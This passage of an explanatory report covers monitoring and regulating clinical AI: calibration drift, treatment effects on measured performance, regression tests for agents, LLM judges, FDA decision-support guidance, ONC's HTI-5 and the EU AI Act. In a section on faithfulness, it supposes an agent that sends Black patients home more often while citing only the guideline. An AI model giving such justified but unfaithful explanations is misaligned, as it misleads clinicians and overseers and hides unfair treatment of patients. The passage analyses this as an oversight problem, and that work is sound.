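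The hospital should decide in advance who may take each step, because a committee that meets monthly can't respond to a dangerous fault between meetings. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers track drift and stability while hospitals check that the software is safe in their workflow. A hospital would then depend on the developer to report problems promptly, so the contract should require this.

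Researchers haven't settled which results should trigger action, according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews. Alabi and colleagues suggest accepting calibration slopes from 0.90 to 1.10. The slopes for all four of Kopanitsa's systems eventually fell below that range, but the German results suggest that a hospital should also check whether net benefit has changed.

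Recalibrating a model when its calibration worsens may work better than recalibrating on a fixed schedule. Davis, Dorn and colleagues built three models using data from 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals and simulated ten years of monitoring. Whenever calibration worsened, their software selected the smallest correction that would help. The model predicting deaths needed two corrections over the decade, while the one predicting readmissions needed six, including two in 2014 and two in 2020.

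These corrections changed overall performance more than they changed the gaps in performance between men and women or between Black and white patients. Some gaps narrowed and others widened, so a hospital should check performance in these subgroups again after every recalibration.

### When a model's success looks like an error

Treatment can also make an accurate model look miscalibrated. In the earlier calibration example, a model gave 1,000 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, the hospital advised antibiotics for all of them, and 100 had sepsis. The model could have stated twice the true risk, but the same result would also occur if 200 patients would have developed sepsis without treatment and early antibiotics prevented half of those cases. The 20% estimate would then be correct for untreated patients, and the alerts would have helped prevent 100 cases.

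Both explanations fit the same counts, but they require different responses. If the hospital recalibrates the risk to 10%, these patients fall below its 15% threshold and stop receiving early antibiotics. If the alerts had been preventing sepsis, 200 of the next 1,000 such patients would develop it instead of 100. The monitoring software would then report that the model underestimates risk, and the hospital would raise the estimate back to 20%.

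Successful treatment also lowers the AUC. Suppose another 1,000 patients have a correctly stated risk of 10%, receive no alert, and 100 of them develop sepsis. Both groups have the same sepsis rate, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model appears useless, although it correctly identified who needed treatment. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that the measured performance of T-MACS, a model for patients with suspected heart attacks, may fall simply because hospitals use it.

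This effect might explain part of the drift in Kopanitsa's study. The slopes fell furthest in the two systems that alerted staff or listed patients for urgent review, and treating high-risk patients successfully would lower the slope. The analysis did not adjust for treatment, so it can't distinguish worse predictions from better care. The drift in the tooth-loss model is easier to interpret, because nobody used its predictions to treat the people in the survey.

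### Ways to separate drift from treatment

A hospital could monitor the model using only patients who didn't receive the treatment, but doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose they ignore the alert for 200 patients who look well, and 24 of them (12%) develop sepsis. If the model predicted a risk above 12%, it will seem to overestimate risk, but it may be right about the average patient with those measurements.

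*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that data biased by doctors' choices can still be useful. If the bias is the same every month, a rise from 12% to 18% indicates a change in the model or the patients. The paper's version of the CUSUM controls false alarms even when the model and doctors' responses to it change. But this method assumes that outcomes are known immediately, and it detects little if doctors treat nearly everyone in the group where the model has failed.

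Another option is to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, by comparing them with similar untreated ones. This uses more of the data but requires a record of everything that influenced the doctor's choice. If doctors treat patients because they have mottled skin but don't record it, the comparison will be wrong. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulations of a readmission model, and found that the choice of procedure affects how quickly an alarm comes, how easy the alarm is to interpret and which assumptions the monitoring needs.

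The most reliable method is to withhold alerts from some patients at random. Its cost is easy to calculate if the alerts really do halve the risk:

| Flagged patients without an alert | Expected cases of sepsis | Extra cases caused by withholding alerts | 95% interval if the observed-to-expected ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.57 to 1.74 |
| 500 | 100 | 50 | 0.84 to 1.19 |

Withholding alerts from the smaller group harms fewer people but provides little information about calibration, and a precise estimate would not justify fifty avoidable cases of sepsis. Withholding alerts is easier to defend before anyone knows whether they help. In that case, the hospital would be running a small trial of the alerts as well as monitoring the model.

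### Checking an agent before and after each update

For an agent, a hospital can detect many changes before they reach patients by keeping a set of past cases and running each new version on them. Software developers call this a regression test. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes an agent's behaviour:

D = cases in which the old and new versions choose different outcomes ÷ all cases tested

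The outcomes are broad types, such as answering, abstaining, calling a clinician or authorising an action. If two versions produce different outcomes on 14 of 200 cases, D is 7%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so clinicians have to inspect all 14.

Chance can also produce differences. If there are two possible outcomes and an agent chooses the unusual one in 5% of its runs on every case, two runs of the same version will differ on about 9.5% of cases. The hospital should therefore run the old version twice to measure how often its outcomes differ by chance.

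D also misses changes within an answer. If the old version recommends a safe antibiotic for Mrs Hall and the new one recommends penicillin, D stays the same because both versions answered. Reviewers need to score the advice and check that each cited source exists, is the current version, contains what the agent attributes to it, and applies to this patient.

Old cases can't represent new kinds of patients, so the hospital also has to audit traces from current use. A random sample of 100 traces has an 87% chance of including at least one serious fault if 2% of runs contain one, but only an 18% chance if the rate is 0.2%. Auditors can find rare faults faster by adding risky cases, such as drug orders and advice that doctors overrode, but they can estimate the overall fault rate only from the random sample.

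Since a full trace can take hours to read, hospitals may use another language model as a judge. The judge can change too, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having it regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already marked. If its scores on those cases change, the judge has changed. Clinicians also need to review new cases, including ones the judge rejected, because a judge that is still reliable on the fixed set may be wrong about them.

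An audit is more useful if it shows which part to repair. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes TRACE, a system that has screened patients' questions for emergencies since June 2026. It translates a question, extracts the symptoms and applies written rules. In one test case, it extracted the right symptom but missed the emergency, because the relevant rules covered only women enrolled in a high-risk pregnancy programme. The medical team can fix such an error by editing the rule, without retraining a model. In the paper's tests, however, TRACE caught only 81% of emergencies, and about 38% of its alarms were false.

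### What hospitals monitor

Most American hospitals say they monitor their predictive models, but many don't monitor all of them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% of respondents didn't know.

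These figures probably overstate how much useful monitoring takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited replied, and the published categories don't distinguish a weekly calibration check from a single review a year after launch. In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluation, most often a dedicated AI committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). Several groups may catch more problems, but each may also assume another will act.

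AHCJ's *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. The researchers it quotes suggest that other hospitals may skip evaluation because of cost, a lack of technical staff, or a belief that nobody requires it.

Much less is known about how hospitals monitor language models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the 2024 questions about evaluation as covering only predictive AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Most used it to write notes from recorded consultations, but a third used it to summarise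 charts for nurse handovers, where an omitted allergy could affect the next treatment decision.

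## What regulators require to be explained, tested and monitored

Hospitals that can't check their software thoroughly may hope that a regulator has. In the United States, that depends mainly on whether the software is legally a medical device. Developers generally need FDA authorisation to sell an AI device, but not to sell software that falls outside the definition.

### The US test for software that isn't a device

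Congress removed some decision support from the device category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document published in January, explains how the agency applies the law. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, notes and clinical guidelines.
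3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Software that analyses a chest X-ray is a medical device because it processes an image, but software that analyses the radiologist's written report can be exempt. Similarly, a single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings count as a pattern.

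Whether clinical decision support software needs FDA review before sale depends partly on its interpretability. If a doctor can independently check the reasons for its advice and the software meets the other criteria, the developer can sell it without FDA review, and the doctor's review takes the place of the FDA's. The developer should still tell the doctor how it validated the software, but the FDA doesn't check those results before the software goes on sale.

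### What the clinician should be able to review

Suppose Mrs Hall lives in the United States and has recovered from her infection. At a routine visit, an agent advises her family doctor on her blood pressure tablets. The FDA recommends showing the doctor four kinds of information:

| Information | Example for this agent |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | For family doctors treating adults with high blood pressure |
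| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Recent blood pressure, creatinine, potassium and current medicines |
| A plain-language account of the method, its data and its validation | It matches the record to a named version of a guideline, and its tests included few patients over 80 |
| Facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Which of her results met the guideline's criteria, and that it found no potassium result |

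These FDA recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. But they apply even if the software is complex or proprietary, so a developer who follows them can't use trade secrecy as a reason not to explain the method. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading clinicians.

The agency gives two examples of software that fails the review criterion. The first suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and states its purpose and intended users. But clinicians can't see which inputs it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The second ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best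 match the patient.

Both developers could fix most of these problems by disclosing more, without changing the software's recommendations. The mammogram software would also have to show its most influential variables. Its developer might use SHAP to identify them, but SHAP can attribute influence to an input that the model never uses.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the review criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check its advice. It also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a device. An automatic NEWS2 alarm would probably be one too, even though anyone with the chart can recalculate the score.

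The FDA treats two models of cardiovascular risk differently, although both use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that rises in heart failure. It does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, but it regulates the software as a device if it predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. Both models could be equally easy to understand, but a doctor planning long-term prevention has time to check the prediction.

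The FDA doesn't say how much time is enough. It tolerates software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, but treats software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily readings as a device. A developer whose model predicts deterioration within a week would have to ask the agency. According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA might consider many health care settings time-critical.

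### One recommendation instead of several

The FDA interprets the law as exempting software that offers options, so software that gives one specific answer does not strictly qualify. But in its new guidance, the agency says it won't enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

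Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as more explicit permission for single recommendations. "Permission" is slightly too strong, because the FDA is only choosing not to enforce its rules and could reverse that choice without a new law.

The new policy also depends on calibration. The FDA allows software to name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but it doesn't define this as a probability. An overconfident model would underestimate how likely the alternatives are. If it gives heart failure a 2% probability and the true figure is 15%, the software may show the doctor only pneumonia, and she would have less reason to consider heart failure.

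If Mrs Hall's original agent were used in an American emergency department, the FDA would assess its functions separately. Its advice about which antibiotic to use resembles the example the FDA tolerates, but its advice to treat her for sepsis within the hour is time-critical. The sepsis function would therefore probably need authorisation even if the antibiotic function did not.

### Whether a language-model agent can qualify

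An agent is more likely to qualify for the FDA's exemption if its advice isn't urgent. The blood pressure agent could log every record it opened, quote the guideline's rule and list the results it couldn't find. It would then closely resemble one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program that matches the records of patients with kidney failure to a treatment guideline and reports missing inputs.

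The language model is harder to describe. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data behind a recommendation represent their patients, but the companies that supply large language models rarely disclose their training data in detail. The agency also treats software as a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. The language model's training influenced which guideline it selected and how it applied that guideline to Mrs Hall, although a developer could argue that the agent's advice comes from the guideline rather than the training data.

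An agent may also open different records on different runs, so its inputs are hard to state in advance. A narrow agent with a fixed list of inputs and a fixed library of guidelines could plausibly qualify, but a general assistant that searches the web and answers any clinical question probably could not. Developers can't be certain about either, because the guidance gives no example of a language-model agent.

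### Whether the stated basis has to be the real one

The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the evidence that justifies it or the factors that produced it. Congress wanted clinicians to rely on their own judgement, and knowing the evidence may be enough for that. If Mrs Hall's doctor confirms that the lactate and the guideline support antibiotics, the doctor has made her own decision, even if the agent recommended them because of the ambulance crew's note.

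Some of the FDA's recommendations imply that the basis given for the software's advice must also be faithful. The agency faults the mammogram software for hiding the variables that influenced its advice, and wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. However, it recommends no test of faithfulness. It suggests usability testing for some developers, but this can only show whether clinicians understand an explanation, not whether it is true. A developer could therefore present a false explanation without knowing it.

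A justified but unfaithful explanation can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a guideline allows doctors to send certain patients home or observe them overnight, and an agent recommends sending Black patients home more often than other patients. Its explanations cite only the guideline. A doctor who checks each recommendation would find nothing wrong, because the guideline supports both options. To discover the pattern, someone would have to compare many patients or rerun the same cases with the recorded race changed.

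The law also assumes that clinicians won't rely too much on advice if they can review its basis. The CORA experiment gives reason to doubt this, since physicians resisted wrong advice less often when a citation seemed to support it.

### Devices and planned updates

If software counts as a medical device, its developer must give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, though this evidence seldom includes a trial of patient outcomes. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that applications for AI devices describe the model, its data and its performance in relevant subgroups. It also recommended plans for monitoring some devices after release.

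A developer normally needs another FDA review before making a change to an AI device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, which could delay the correction of a drifting model. In 2022 Congress allowed developers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without another application.

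For a sepsis model, the plan might allow the developer to correct the calibration intercept and release the new version only if its observed-to-expected ratio on new patients is between 0.9 and 1.1. The plan should also specify how many sepsis cases the test needs. If 10% of patients have sepsis, a perfectly calibrated model would fail this test by chance about 14% of the time with 200 sepsis cases and about 4% of the time with 400.

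Such a plan works better for recalibrating a model than for replacing a language model. The FDA wants developers to describe specific changes that they can test, but nobody can describe how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. A developer that uses another company's model also can't follow its plan if that company changes the model without notice.

### Model information in US health records

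American hospitals have also received information about models under rules for electronic health record software, but the main requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and providers must use certified products to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The facts include who built and funded the tool, its training data, its known risks, its validation results and the plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability* explains that the requirements would probably also cover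 language models these developers supplied for decision support.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published in October and known as HTI-5, is meant to reduce the burden on developers. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. But it still dropped the requirements for model information and risk management, as planned, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

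ONC's main argument for dropping the requirement is that few clinicians looked at the information. The evidence for this came from developers, who had to pay for compliance, but it is believable because a doctor on a night shift has little time to read about a model's training data. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the information was mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. The original Epic sepsis model supports the commenters' point. A hospital committee that knew how the model defined sepsis and which inputs it used could have questioned it before any doctor saw an alert.

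Decision support must meet the review criterion to be exempt from FDA device review, and the FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing their data and validation. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for tools outside device review. But no regulator checks before sale that these tools meet the criterion, and the FDA's criteria don't cover purely administrative tools.

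Hospitals can still require the information in their contracts. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to taking on this work. It will probably be hardest for small or poorer hospitals, which already do less local testing and have less power to negotiate. They are unlikely to get lower prices in return. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in new technology. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, but it hasn't committed to new transparency requirements.

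### The EU AI Act

EU law has no direct equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device that an outside body must assess. The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in such devices, and systems for triaging emergency patients, as high-risk.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on transparency, requires developers to provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how they measured it, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Developers and hospitals must both monitor the system in use, and hospitals must generally keep its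 automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. If triage software in a French hospital gives a patient a low priority and the delay harms her, she could ask the hospital to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose doctor followed a cancer model's advice would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

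Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses such as triage from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, which would leave more of their regulation to existing device law.

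### Accreditation guidance and numerical standards

Hospital accreditation could fill some of these gaps, because it applies to the hospital rather than the product. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, published voluntary guidance. They advise hospitals to make named people responsible for AI, ask vendors how they tested each tool, look for bias, monitor performance, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. They did not make following the guidance a condition of accreditation.

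| Rules or guidance | Explanation | Validation | Calibration | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on exempt software | Clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation | Developer describes the results | No specific recommendation | Developer keeps sources up to date |
| FDA rules for AI devices | Developer provides instructions and labelling | FDA reviews the evidence before sale | No general standard, but a change plan can set one | Depends on the device |
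| US health record rules until 28 December 2026 | Developer provides 31 facts about each predictive tool | Developer reports methods and results | No required measure | Developer describes its plans |
| US health record rules from that date | No required model information | No required report | No required measure | No required plan |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | Users can interpret the output, and some patients can request an explanation | Developer tests the system and states its accuracy | No required measure | Developer and hospital both monitor |
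| Joint Commission guidance | Hospital trains staff and informs patients | Hospital asks the vendor for results | No numerical target | Hospital monitors, voluntarily |

None of these sets a minimum AUC, an acceptable range for the calibration slope or a maximum error rate for clinical decision support in general. A single threshold would be hard to justify, because miscalibration doesn't always make decisions worse, as the ADNEX example showed.

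Under the current rules, a developer can report a high AUC and describe its method clearly without ever showing whether about 40 in 100 patients given a 40% risk have the predicted outcome. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every developer of a risk model to publish a calibration curve, with its uncertainty, for the intended patients. For a language model, the equivalent would be to compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on real records.
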